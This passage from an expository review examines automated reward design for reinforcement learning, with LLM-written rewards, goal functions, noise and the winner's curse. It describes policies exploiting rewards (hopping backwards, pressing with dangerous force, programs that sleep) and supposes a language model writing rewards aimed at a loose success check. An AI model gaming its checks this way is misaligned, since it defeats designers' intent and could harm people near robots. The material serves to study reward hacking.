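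The other columns suggest that 110 taught competent play more than cooperation, since an agent trying to keep rallies going has no reason to be among the best at winning points. Over eight tests between 2 and 9 million steps, 110 and 010 averaged almost the same rally length, 187.34 and 187.29 steps. But agents trained on 110 won an average of 180 points per test, and those trained on 010 won only 86. Of the eight signals, only 100, the signal for winning, led to more points won than 110.

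Muszyński and colleagues report all three searches as successes and do not raise this objection, which is based on the arithmetic of their goal function. They do remark that 110 was an unexpected signal for cooperation and also did well at winning. The point counts don't show how the agent placed its shots, so settling whether it was cooperating would require examining its play.

The goal function for winning also has a gap, though it was harmless in this case. It counts points won and ignores points lost, so the agent with the best score, 494, was still narrowly behind in the same test, having conceded 499. Subtracting points lost would still have ranked 100 first at 8 million steps, with −5 against −6 for 110.

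### High scores from unnatural movement

Pong has only eight possible rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined much larger searches, using its framework, BIRD, to compare six published methods and two new ones under matched conditions on 21 simulated control tasks. In a standard search, the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds, so the search trained 40 policies.

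The model that wrote the candidate rewards did not see the benchmark's hand-written reference reward, but five of the eight methods used it to select among them. These methods chose the candidate whose policy earned the highest return on the reference reward, except on the Meta-World suite, where a success flag was available. The reference reward was therefore their goal function outside Meta-World.

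Two of the paper's authors then rated 257 video clips of trained policies. They judged how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural it looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected someone to do the task. Of these clips, 67 came from HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or to crawl through a tunnel. Nine of the HumanoidBench policies scored above 75 per cent on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The videos show limbs flailing wildly. The raters gave the lowest possible score in 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for this suite and marked all 73 as high-confidence.

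The walking reward multiplies three scores, for upright posture, for moving forward at about 1 metre per second, and for low control effort. As the paper describes it, the formula has no term for taking steps or for facing the direction of travel. To test whether the learning algorithm caused the strange movement, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, and both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the trained policies. Movements that hardly anyone would call walking or crawling can therefore score highly, whatever algorithm finds them.

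In a second example, from a suite of assistive-robot tasks called Assistax, a policy that was supposed to scratch an itch on a patient's arm also scored at least 75 per cent on its reference reward. At one point it pressed on the arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of a 300-kilogram mass. Going by an international standard for robots that work alongside people, that is enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax measure of human preferences. The reference reward includes a term for force, but when a reward adds up several terms over 1,000 steps, a moment of dangerous force can lower the total by less than the policy gains elsewhere.

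The human study was small, and both raters were authors who knew its purpose, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. They chose clips to cover a range of scores, so nine out of 67 does not estimate how often a search's winning policy moves unnaturally. The clips also did not include policies trained directly on the reference reward, so the study can't show whether reward search makes unnatural movement more common or whether the reference reward alone accounts for it. The result for the two scripted policies is more reliable, since their scores don't depend on the raters.

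High scores were a better guide to task completion on Meta-World, where a robot arm presses buttons and opens drawers. The rank correlation between the benchmark score and the raters' judgement of completion was 0.78 there, against 0.26 on HumanoidBench. This may be partly because a pressed button is easier to see than a correct walking speed. Of the 75 clips in the whole study with a high completion rating, 11 were also rated very unnatural.

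### Is an outcome easier to specify than a reward?

There is still a good case for reward search despite these examples. A designer who writes a reward by hand has to decide both what counts as success and how much to reward each step towards it. For example, the standard reward for a simulated walking humanoid combines speed and time upright with penalties for control effort and impacts, each with its own weight. With reward search, the designer can supply a simpler measure, such as distance travelled, and leave the weights to the search.

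Faust and colleagues tested this by selecting rewards either on a simple measure of the outcome or on the return from the standard reward. On most tasks, the two methods produced policies that performed about equally well. On the walking humanoid, selecting for distance produced the policies that travelled furthest with both learning algorithms. They conclude that a simple objective can replace much of the manual tuning, but their evidence is mainly scores.

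Hand-written rewards have the same gap between what they measure and what their designers intend. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The hand-written reward in Lee and colleagues' package task also failed, although the paper is inconsistent about how. According to the text, the humanoid reached the package but didn't complete the delivery, while according to a caption, it succeeded by kicking or throwing the package. People also wrote the reward that BIRD's hopping policy exploits, and an agent trained directly on that reward could exploit the same loophole.

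The two approaches differ more in how designers discover the gap. Faust and colleagues describe the usual manual process as a cycle: the designer trains a policy, watches it, adds a term for energy or an upright torso if the movement looks wrong, and trains again. The designer may never have written down that the robot shouldn't flail, but will notice when it does. An automatic search uses the goal score instead of this visual check for every candidate in every round. By the time anyone watches the winner, the search may have used all its rounds to refine an exploit.

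The case for evolved rewards is therefore strongest where a simple measure, such as whether a drawer is open, covers nearly everything the designer cares about. It is weaker where how the task is done matters as much as the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that better search methods will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The study did not test this hypothesis over time, but it follows from the selection argument if the search can find exploits.

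### Choosing outcomes, limits and several goals

A designer can start by describing the finished state in enough detail to exclude outcomes that score well without completing the task. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues list conditions that the original reward lacked: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. The outcome may also have to last. The Meta-World score in BIRD counts an episode as a success if the success flag is on for at least one step, so a policy that reaches the right position and then loses it gets full credit. A goal function for the humanoid that repeatedly stood up and fell down could require it to stay standing for the last few seconds of the test.

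Force and effort need explicit limits because an average can hide a short violation. For example, the goal function might be the share of 1,000 steps on which a scratching tool is on target with acceptable force, which is roughly how BIRD scores the Assistax tasks. A gentle policy with 850 good steps scores 0.85. A rougher policy has 900 good steps but presses dangerously hard on five of the others, and the search keeps it because it scores 0.90. If any dangerous step instead reduces the whole episode's score to zero, the rougher policy scores 0 and the search keeps the gentle one.

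Early in the search, every candidate may break a limit like this, so all of them tie at zero and the search has no direction to follow. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, reports that program search without a smooth score tends either to stagnate or to exploit loopholes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a problem about cylinders that must touch one another, where scoring each arrangement by the distances between the cylinders worked better than counting how many touched, because near misses earned partial credit. For a force limit, the designer could rank every policy that breaks it below every policy that respects it, and rank the violators by how far they exceed it, so that the search can progress even when no policy is within the limit.

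Limits can have loopholes too. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a program-repair system whose users capped the processor time of each candidate program. Some of the evolved programs then slept forever, which used no processor time. A cap on a walking robot's effort could similarly favour a robot that stands still, so the cap needs to be combined with a minimum distance.

Using several goals at once keeps a gain on one measure from hiding a loss on another. In *EvoNav*, the model that mutates the navigation rewards receives the raw value of each metric instead of a single ranking, so it can combine, for example, a parent that is good at avoiding collisions with one that is good at making progress. When selecting candidates, a designer can keep each one unless another is at least as good on all measures and better on at least one. In Pong, adding points won as a second measure would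 separate 110 from 010, which rally length alone barely distinguishes. If the search instead adds the measures into one total, the designer has to choose weights again, and a large gain in speed can once more offset a collision.

It also helps to look for exploits before the search starts. The AlphaEvolve users in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* had a critique agent, a language model prompted with a list of common loopholes, that reviewed each experiment during setup. It caught many of these loopholes, but new reward hacks still often appeared once evolution began.

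A goal function can't score some requirements until the designer changes the simulation. Lehman notes that experiments in evolutionary robotics usually use bare environments with only walls, a robot and the objects needed for the task, so side effects can't occur. A cleaning robot evolved in an empty room will get the same score whether or not its way of moving would knock over a vase. To select against breakage, the designer has to put fragile objects in the room and include them in the goal function.

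## Generating and mutating candidate rewards

A goal function can only rank the rewards that a search proposes. If no candidate teaches a robot to carry things gently, even a goal function that counts breakages can't select one that does. The possible candidates depend on how rewards are represented and which parts of them mutation can change.

### What mutation changes

Suppose a wheeled robot has to carry a cup of water to a table, and the goal function is the share of test runs in which the cup arrives. The table below shows four forms of an invented reward for this task, each with one mutation. At each step, "progress" is how much closer the robot came to the table, "holding" is 1 if the robot has the cup and 0 otherwise, "spill" is the water lost, and "tilt" is the angle of the cup in degrees.

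| Form | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Table of values | 1 for holding the cup at the table, 0.1 for holding it elsewhere, 0 otherwise | 0.1 becomes 0.001 |
| Weights on fixed terms | 2 × progress − 0.5 × spill − 0.1 × effort | 2 × progress − 0.2 × spill − 0.1 × effort |
| Small program | progress 2 × | progress holding × |
| Code from a language model | 2 × progress + 0.5 × holding | 2 × progress × holding − 0.1 × max(0, tilt − 10) |

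A table of values has a separate number for each situation. If a run ends when the cup arrives, the robot in the first row can earn 10 by circling the room with the cup for 100 steps, but little more than 1 by delivering it quickly. The mutation cuts that 10 to 0.1. Tables work only in small worlds. Singh and colleagues needed four numbers for their agent that had to drink before it could eat. If the table also included the agent's position on the 36 squares, it would need 4 × 36 = 144 numbers. Even with only two possible values for each number, there would be 2<sup>144</sup>, or more than 10<sup>43</sup>, tables to try.

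Evolving only the weights on a fixed set of terms, as in the work of Faust and colleagues, keeps the search small. If a reward for carrying a cup has a term for spilling but none for tilt, mutation can change the penalty for spilling but can't add one for tilting the cup. Whoever chooses the terms therefore decides in advance which aspects of behaviour can affect the reward.

Genetic programming can build new reward terms. Niekum used PushGP, whose programs store quantities on a stack. Each operation replaces the top entries with its result. In the third row, the original program doubles progress. The mutated program multiplies progress by "holding" instead, so the robot gets credit for approaching the table only while it has the cup.

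Niekum tested this on Singh and colleagues' hunger and thirst task. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best one outperformed the best table from the exhaustive search, because its values no longer had to lie on a grid. Adding the agent's two coordinates slowed the search until about the tenth generation, but then led to a slightly better reward.

Random changes to a program can also produce nonsense. If mutation swaps "progress" for "tilt", the program becomes "tilt holding ×" and rewards the robot for tipping the cup it is carrying. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, say that random substitutions like this often give invalid or incoherent rewards. Their method uses one language model to choose which rewards to alter and describe the changes in words, and a second to write the code.

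A language model can rewrite any part of the reward. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues give the model a description of the task and the environment's code. After each round they add the best reward so far, its score and a summary of how the values of its terms changed during training. The summary might show, for example, that the robot in the last row earned its bonus for holding the cup without going anywhere.

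Later methods give the model more specific instructions. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one instruction for adding or removing terms and another for changing weights. Other instructions tell the model to borrow terms from high-scoring rewards, or to write something structurally different from what the search has tried. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides such jobs among three roles. One proposes new terms, one rescales and smooths the best reward, and one combines two good rewards. *EvoNav* gives its model a starting template with a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for collisions and a term for the remaining distance.

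Language models don't use all of this freedom. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most of the rewards in its searches were weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients. A search over code can therefore end up close to a search over weights for terms the model chose in the first round.

### What mutation can repair

Many plausible rewards don't train a useful policy. In one Eureka run described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. All eight passed code checks, but the success rates of the policies they trained ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, likewise found that the average candidate fails and that a designer needs several runs to find a good one. A person who writes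 one reward and gets a robot that doesn't move may not know which term caused the problem, but a search can try many alternatives and build on one that works.

It is less clear how much of this comes from mutation and how much from trying many rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared ways of spending a budget of 16 candidates, from one round of 16 independent rewards to 16 rounds that each revised a single reward. On seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, how the budget was split made little difference. On three harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and picking up an object), a single round did worst, so revising rewards based on training results did help there. Pushing an object showed the opposite trend, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

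Mutation can also take a search beyond one designer's habits. A person who always includes a bonus for approaching the target may never try a reward without one, but random mutation may remove it. A language model also tends to repeat certain patterns, so Chang and colleagues prompt it in one of its roles to depart from the existing rewards. On six simulated robot tasks, their method averaged 2.49 on a scale where the benchmark's hand-written rewards score 1, compared with 1.46 for Eureka using the same language model.

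These scores measure success on the goal function, though, and mutation has no other information about what the designer wants unless the search space or the prompt contains it. The search in *Habitats* has no outside goal function. Bolouri and colleagues train a policy on each reward and then test every policy on every reward in the population. A reward survives if its own policy scores higher on it than all the other policies and a random policy do. They wanted a varied collection of behaviours, and the final populations were 1.8 times as diverse, by their measure, as those from a version without the planning model. But if this method were applied to the robot with the cup, a reward for tipping out the water could survive as easily as a reward for delivering it.

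### Safety instructions in the prompt

A language model has an advantage over random mutation because it has learned from a great deal of human writing. For example, it may penalize jerky movement, as engineers commonly do, even if the goal function doesn't measure jerkiness. Candidate rewards can therefore include parts of the intended task that the goal function leaves out, but selection may remove them.

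*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for robots that train in simulation and are then used in the real world. A policy can often score higher in simulation by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally. The model receives feedback based on that score, so it increasingly writes rewards without safety terms, such as a penalty on motor force. DrEureka therefore adds a safety instruction to the task description, so that the model includes terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the movement. The rest of the reward search works as in Eureka.

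Ma and colleagues tested the result on a small four-legged robot that had to walk at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track. DrEureka also has the language model choose settings for domain randomisation, which means varying friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that the policy can cope with differences between simulation and reality. The average results on the real robot were as follows:

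| Reward | Domain randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | hand-written | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | none | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | from the language model | 1.66 | 4.64 |

The two middle rows give the clearest evidence about the instruction, since neither policy was trained with domain randomisation. The robot trained on the ordinary Eureka reward could not walk at all, while the one trained on the DrEureka reward covered most of the track. But all the DrEureka rows use the same reward function, so part of the difference could come from luck in the search for that reward. The experiment also shows only that the robot walked better, not that it was safe in any wider sense.

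The safety instruction changes what the model proposes, but the search still selects candidates by simulation score. If one candidate in a batch has a weak smoothness penalty and scores slightly higher for that reason, the search keeps it. The instruction works best when nearly every candidate contains a reasonable penalty, because the search then has few rewards without one to choose from. The smoothing role in *R2E* has the same limitation. Chang and colleagues keep a pool of five rewards and admit a new one only if it outscores the lowest of them. For Ant, a simulated walking robot, the score is forward speed, so a reward that produces a smoother but slightly slower gait may never enter the pool.

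Ma and colleagues also considered adding penalties by hand after the search. They object that someone then has to define the penalties, and that a penalty too large relative to the rest of the reward can make the robot so cautious that it does very little. If every candidate includes the penalties, the search can at least balance them against the other terms.

### When the model can read the environment's code

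A language model can also tailor a reward to the goal function. Eureka's model reads the environment's code, as Cardenoso and Caarls point out. Suppose that code tests whether the cup has arrived by checking only that it is within 5 centimetres of the middle of the table. The model could then write a reward for bringing the cup that close, whether or not it is upright. A language model could do this in its first draft, while random mutation would have to find the gap through trial and error.

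For reward search, this is a plausible risk more than a documented one. Some methods reduce it by limiting what the model can read. Gao and colleagues provide only the code that defines the agent's observations, and Cardenoso and Caarls only a plain-language description. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* withholds the reference reward. It tested 30 design choices separately, and four clearly raised scores. Adding the rest of the source code to the prompt was not one of the four, which is weak evidence that the models were not gaining much from the code.

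Withholding code doesn't help if it was in the model's training data, which is possible with public benchmarks. Ma and colleagues tested for this in DrEureka by having the model choose its physics randomisation settings without guidance on suitable ranges. A model that had memorised the published settings should have done well, but 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous to run. This suggests the model had not memorised the physics settings, but the test did not cover memorised rewards.

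### Do revisions lead back to the hand-written reward?

If a search were gradually recovering the benchmark designers' intent, we might expect its rewards to become more similar to theirs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured this with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021.

Comparing rewards number by number would be misleading, because two rewards can look different and still favour the same policies. EPIC therefore begins by putting each reward $R$ into a standard form:

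$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr].$$

Here $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are a state, an action and the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the capital letters inside the brackets stand for random states and actions, with $S$ and $S'$ following the same distribution. The added terms cancel any potential-based shaping bonus, which would not have changed the best policy anyway. EPIC then takes a sample of transitions and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is

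$$D(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

It is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the result, because the correlation stays the same.

The researchers applied this to four methods on 14 tasks, running ten five-round searches for each method on each task. They measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward, using 1,024 transitions from a policy that could already do the task. On the ten Meta-World tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 for three of the methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. So although the language model was not shown the reference rewards, it wrote similar ones from the start, either because it shares the designers'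 assumptions or because it had seen the benchmark before.

Further rounds generally did not bring the rewards closer. The average distance on Meta-World rose slightly for every method, by at most 0.06. The distance rose significantly in ten of the 40 combinations of method and task, and fell significantly in one. On four tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the distance rose for two methods and stayed level for a third. It fell by 0.10 for the fourth, mainly on two tasks where that method's first rewards had been little better than random.

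Closeness to the reference reward did not predict the benchmark score either. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached −0.4 or +0.4 on some individual tasks. Singh and colleagues' experiments would lead one to expect this. A designer therefore can't identify a good evolved reward by its resemblance to an expert's, and should not take an unfamiliar one as a sign of reward hacking.

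The distance also gives little information about exploits because it depends on the transitions in the sample, which came from competent policies. If the sample contains no throws, two rewards that closely agree when a robot pushes a package normally could have a small distance between them, even if they score throwing the package differently.

### Screening rewards before training

Because training takes a lot of compute, several methods are designed to reject bad candidates before it starts. Simple checks can catch code that doesn't run or that returns an infinite value. A more ambitious check tests whether the reward favours good behaviour over bad.

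While developing a new search method, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried one such check on Meta-World, which includes a scripted expert for each task. The check required a candidate to give the expert more reward than a policy that acted at random. It rejected none of the roughly 600 candidates, and the researchers later removed it.

The cup-carrying robot shows why so few rewards fail this test. Suppose the table is 5 metres away and the reward is 2 × progress. An expert that carries the cup carefully to the table earns 2 × 5 = 10. A robot that moves at random ends up about as far away as it started and earns roughly 0, so the reward passes. But a robot that races to the table and spills half the water also earns 10. The check compares

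$$R(\text{expert}) > R(\text{random}),$$

while protection against exploits would require

$$R(\text{expert}) > R(\text{exploit}).$$

Almost any reward that refers to the target will meet the first condition. Testing the second condition requires a recording of the exploit, and a designer who had one could correct the goal function instead.

Other filters use better comparisons but have a similar gap. CARD, one of the methods in the benchmark study, checks whether a new reward ranks successful attempts from earlier rounds above failed ones. These attempts come from trained policies, so they are harder to tell apart than an expert and a random policy. In the study's Meta-World runs, though, the benchmark's success flag determines which attempts count as successful. If an exploit triggers that flag, the filter favors rewards that rank the exploit above failed attempts.

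*EvoNav* goes further and trains no policies in its first stage. It ranks recorded robot journeys by fixed rules that put success first, then progress, then collisions. It also ranks the journeys by each candidate reward, and scores the reward by the average rank correlation between the two orderings. A generation takes only minutes of ordinary processor time. But the rules come directly from the metrics that the final policy should improve, so they add nothing that the metrics omit. If the metrics don't measure whether a robot frightens pedestrians, this stage won't favour a reward that discourages it.

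### Drift in terms that don't affect the score

Selection can only improve the parts of a reward that make a difference to the goal score during the search. Suppose the robot's reward is

$$r_t = 2p_t - w s_t,$$

where $p_t$ is its progress in step $t$, $s_t$ is the water it spills and $w$ is the weight of the spill penalty. To save computation, the engineer simulates an empty cup. Then $s_t$ is always 0, and the reward is $2p_t$ whatever the value of $w$. Rewards with a strong spill penalty, no penalty or even a bonus for spilling all train the same policy and, apart from chance, receive the same score.

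The value of $w$ drifts if mutation keeps changing it. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.5 and each generation adds a normally distributed change with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. After $n$ generations, the standard deviation of the total change is $0.1\sqrt{n}$, which reaches 0.5 after 25 generations. At that point there is about a 16 per cent chance that $w$ is negative, in which case the reward encourages the robot to spill water, and nothing in the search results would show this.

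Drift differs from the pressure against safety terms that DrEureka describes. If the simulated cup contained water but the goal function ignored spills, a strong spill penalty might slow the robot and make some deliveries miss the time limit. Selection would then favour a smaller $w$. When the simulated cup is empty, there is no selection pressure on $w$ in either direction.

Selection can remove some irrelevant terms from a reward. When Niekum gave some of his evolving programs extra inputs that were random numbers from 0 to 4, the search slowed down relatively little, apparently because it soon produced programs that ignored them. A random input makes the reward noisy, which presumably slows the agent's learning and lowers the score that selection acts on. A penalty that is always zero causes no such harm and may stay in the reward indefinitely.

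Batali and Grundy (1996) make a similar argument about animals in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*. They call the mechanism an animal uses to evaluate its actions, such as pain, a "motivation system", and argue that it has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates. If so, evolution can't tune an animal's response to a danger its ancestors never met.

A language model doesn't change the weight at random. It may keep a sensible spill penalty through every round because such penalties are conventional. But it may equally well delete the penalty, because Eureka's feedback includes each term's values during training, and a term that stays at zero looks useless. Keeping or deleting the penalty doesn't affect the score, so a spill penalty in the winning reward is not evidence that the search tested it.

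An engineer could try to protect the penalty by fixing $w$ at 0.5 and letting only the other terms evolve. This prevents the sign from changing, but mutation can still weaken the penalty because the best policy depends only on the relative sizes of the terms. Raising the weight on progress from 2 to 20 has the same effect as cutting the spill penalty to a tenth. The engineer would therefore also have to limit the other weights, or simulate a full cup and count the spills in the goal function.

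## Selecting a winner: noise and overfitting

Selection removes many bad rewards without anyone having to work out what is wrong with them. For example, a reward may teach the robot with the cup of water to circle the room or stand still, or teach it nothing. In each case the robot delivers few cups, so its goal score is low and the search drops the reward.

This works only if bad behaviour lowers the goal score, so an exploit that raises the score still passes. A bad reward can also pass by luck, because the score from one training run is noisy. A number called the seed determines the random initial network weights, the agent's random actions and the test episodes, so changing it changes the run. *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020), a study of tuning in reinforcement learning, notes that many methods perform very differently from one seed to another.

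Suppose a reward leads to circling in 70 per cent of training runs and to delivery in the other 30 per cent. A single run will usually reveal the circling. But if a search includes ten such rewards and trains one robot with each, the chance that at least one robot delivers the cup is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97 per cent. The search may then select a reward that usually teaches circling, which is reward hacking at the first level.

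### The best of many noisy scores

Define a reward's true quality as its average goal score over a very large number of training runs. Suppose 40 candidates all have a true quality of 0.50, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of 40 such errors is 2.16 standard deviations on average, so the winner scores about 0.72 and looks 0.22 better than it is. The figures for other numbers of candidates are:

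| Equally good candidates | Highest error, in standard deviations | Amount by which the winner looks better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.24 |

The chosen option tends to disappoint, an effect researchers call the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the idea through work on auctions and managers' decisions.

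Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let $m$ be the average score of all the candidates and $s$ the winner's score. Let $\sigma_q$ be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and $\sigma_e$ that of the random error. If both are normally distributed, the winner's expected true quality is

$$m + h^2 (s - m), \qquad h^2 = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

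*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this result and notes that it has the same form as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. If $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are both 0.10, $h^2$ is 0.5. The best of 40 candidates scores about 0.31 above the average, and half of that lead is luck. If $\sigma_q$ is 0.20 instead, only a fifth of the lead is luck.

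Luck probably matters more in later rounds. By then the language models in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* were mostly adjusting coefficients, which should make the candidates more alike and reduce $\sigma_q$. The noise stays the same, so $h^2$ falls.

The formula also assumes that all scores are equally noisy. If they are not, selection favours rewards with noisier scores. For example, if ten rewards have a true quality of 0.60 and an error of 0.05, and ten others have a true quality of 0.50 and an error of 0.20, the best score averages 0.68 in the first group and 0.81 in the second. The search will therefore usually choose from the worse group.

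How much this matters depends on whether the designer keeps the trained policy or only the reward. A policy that learned well because of a lucky seed is still a good policy, so only luck in the test episodes inflates its score. A designer who trains a new policy with the reward loses the benefit of both kinds of luck. An inflated score also doesn't make the choice wrong if the winner is in fact the best candidate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws this distinction between an inflated score and a wrong choice for experiments that compare several treatments.

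### A second maximum within each run

Many searches also select the best point within each training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests the policy at up to 20 checkpoints in most runs. Its versions of Eureka and two other methods score a candidate by the highest of these results.

Suppose the policy stops improving early, so that the 20 results differ only by chance. If their errors were independent, the best result in one run would be about 1.87 standard deviations too high on average. The best of all 800 results from 40 runs would be about 3.2 standard deviations too high, or 0.32 in the example above. Checkpoints from the same run usually resemble one another, so the true figure is between 0.22 and 0.32.

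A search can avoid the second maximum by choosing the checkpoint with the highest return on the candidate reward and only then measuring its goal score. This may be the checkpoint where the agent exploits the candidate reward most, but if the exploit lowers the goal score, the search will drop the candidate.

### A good reward eliminated by one bad test

Noise can also remove a good reward, as Muszyński and colleagues found in their Pong experiment. The signal that their search selected for winning gave the agent a reward on every step that the ball spent behind the opponent's paddle. They compared it with a more usual baseline that gave a reward only at the moment of scoring. The agents won the following numbers of points in each test:

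| Training steps (millions) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected signal | 312 | 141 | 284 | 341 | 223 | 394 | 494 | 505 | 337 |
| Score-based baseline | 62 | 0 | 256 | 433 | 550 | 577 | 528 | 482 | 361 |

The baseline has the higher average, but at 3 million steps its agent had got stuck, keeping its paddle in the lower part of the screen and hitting the ball only occasionally. Muszyński and colleagues report that this one test would have kept the baseline out of the final round of their search 39 per cent of the time. In the other cases, it presumably reached the final round because it entered the search after the bad test or won a random tie-break.

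The outcome also depends on when the search stops. At 8 million steps, when the search made its final choice, the baseline would have won 528 points to 494, but a million steps later it would have lost 482 to 505.

Muszyński and colleagues see the selected signal's steadier progress as an advantage and suggest that its more frequent rewards may explain it. That is plausible, but they report only one score per signal at each checkpoint, so the baseline's bad test could reflect a real weakness or chance variation in one run. Their search was also fairly tolerant of noise, because it dropped only the worst signal for each goal. Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round, so a single unlucky run may eliminate a good reward.

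### Rewards that suit one learner

Averaging over many seeds would remove the luck, but the winner could still be good only for the learning algorithm used in the search. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call this overfitting. In the notation used earlier, $S(r, \ell)$ is the expected goal score of learner $\ell$ when it trains on reward $r$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to learner $\ell_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ satisfies

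$$S(r_1, \ell_1) > S(r_2, \ell_1) \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\ell}[S(r_1, \ell)] < \mathbb{E}_{\ell}[S(r_2, \ell)],$$

where the average runs over all the learners of interest. "Learner" here covers the algorithm, its settings and the environment.

Booth and colleagues tested this on a version of Singh and colleagues' task in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and the goal function counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry, added up over all of training. They built 5,196 rewards, each with one number for every combination of hunger and thirst. They then trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward, for 2,000 episodes, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. (The learning rate controls how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates.)

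In a second experiment they kept the settings fixed and changed the algorithm, comparing Q-learning with three neural-network methods (PPO, A2C and DDQN). This took more computation, so they used only 107 rewards. They ranked the rewards by goal score under each algorithm and measured the agreement between each pair of rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

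| Change of learner | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that two randomly chosen rewards rank in the same order under both learners 56 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. These figures probably overstate the disagreement, because noise in the averages over ten agents would put many similar rewards in different orders even if the true rankings were identical.

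The repeat experiments are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues took the rewards whose scores changed most between settings and trained Q-learning agents on them 1,000 more times. One reward was second best of the 5,196 at a discount factor of 0.99. Its agents averaged about 99,000 steps without hunger at that setting, but only about 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.5. A difference that large over so many runs can't be due to chance.

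The repeats also show the winner's curse. The largest gap between DDQN and A2C came from a reward that averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a gap that was still large but little more than half the original.

In another case, the wrong reward came first in the initial tests. The reward that ranked first at a discount factor of 0.8 averaged about 88,000 over 1,000 new runs, while a reward that had ranked first at 0.99 averaged about 107,000 when tested at 0.8. Ten runs per candidate were evidently too few to identify the best of 5,196.

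That second reward also did well at all three discount factors, which shows that one reward can suit several learners. It gives −0.05 for a hungry step and 0.5 for any other, whether or not the agent is thirsty. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the goal function. In Singh and colleagues' original experiment, by contrast, the best reward also penalised thirst. The agents in the newer experiment trained for much longer, so they may have needed less help from the reward. That would fit Sorg's account of rewards that make up for a learner's limits.

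### Experts who design rewards by trial and error

Designing a reward by hand is an informal version of the same search. Knox points out in a set of lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, that the designer tests each version of the reward with a chosen learning algorithm and so can overfit the reward to it. In Booth and colleagues' survey on trial-and-error reward design, which Ma and colleagues cite in *Eureka*, seven of the 24 respondents had seen their agent exploit a loophole in the reward and had rewritten the reward to close it.

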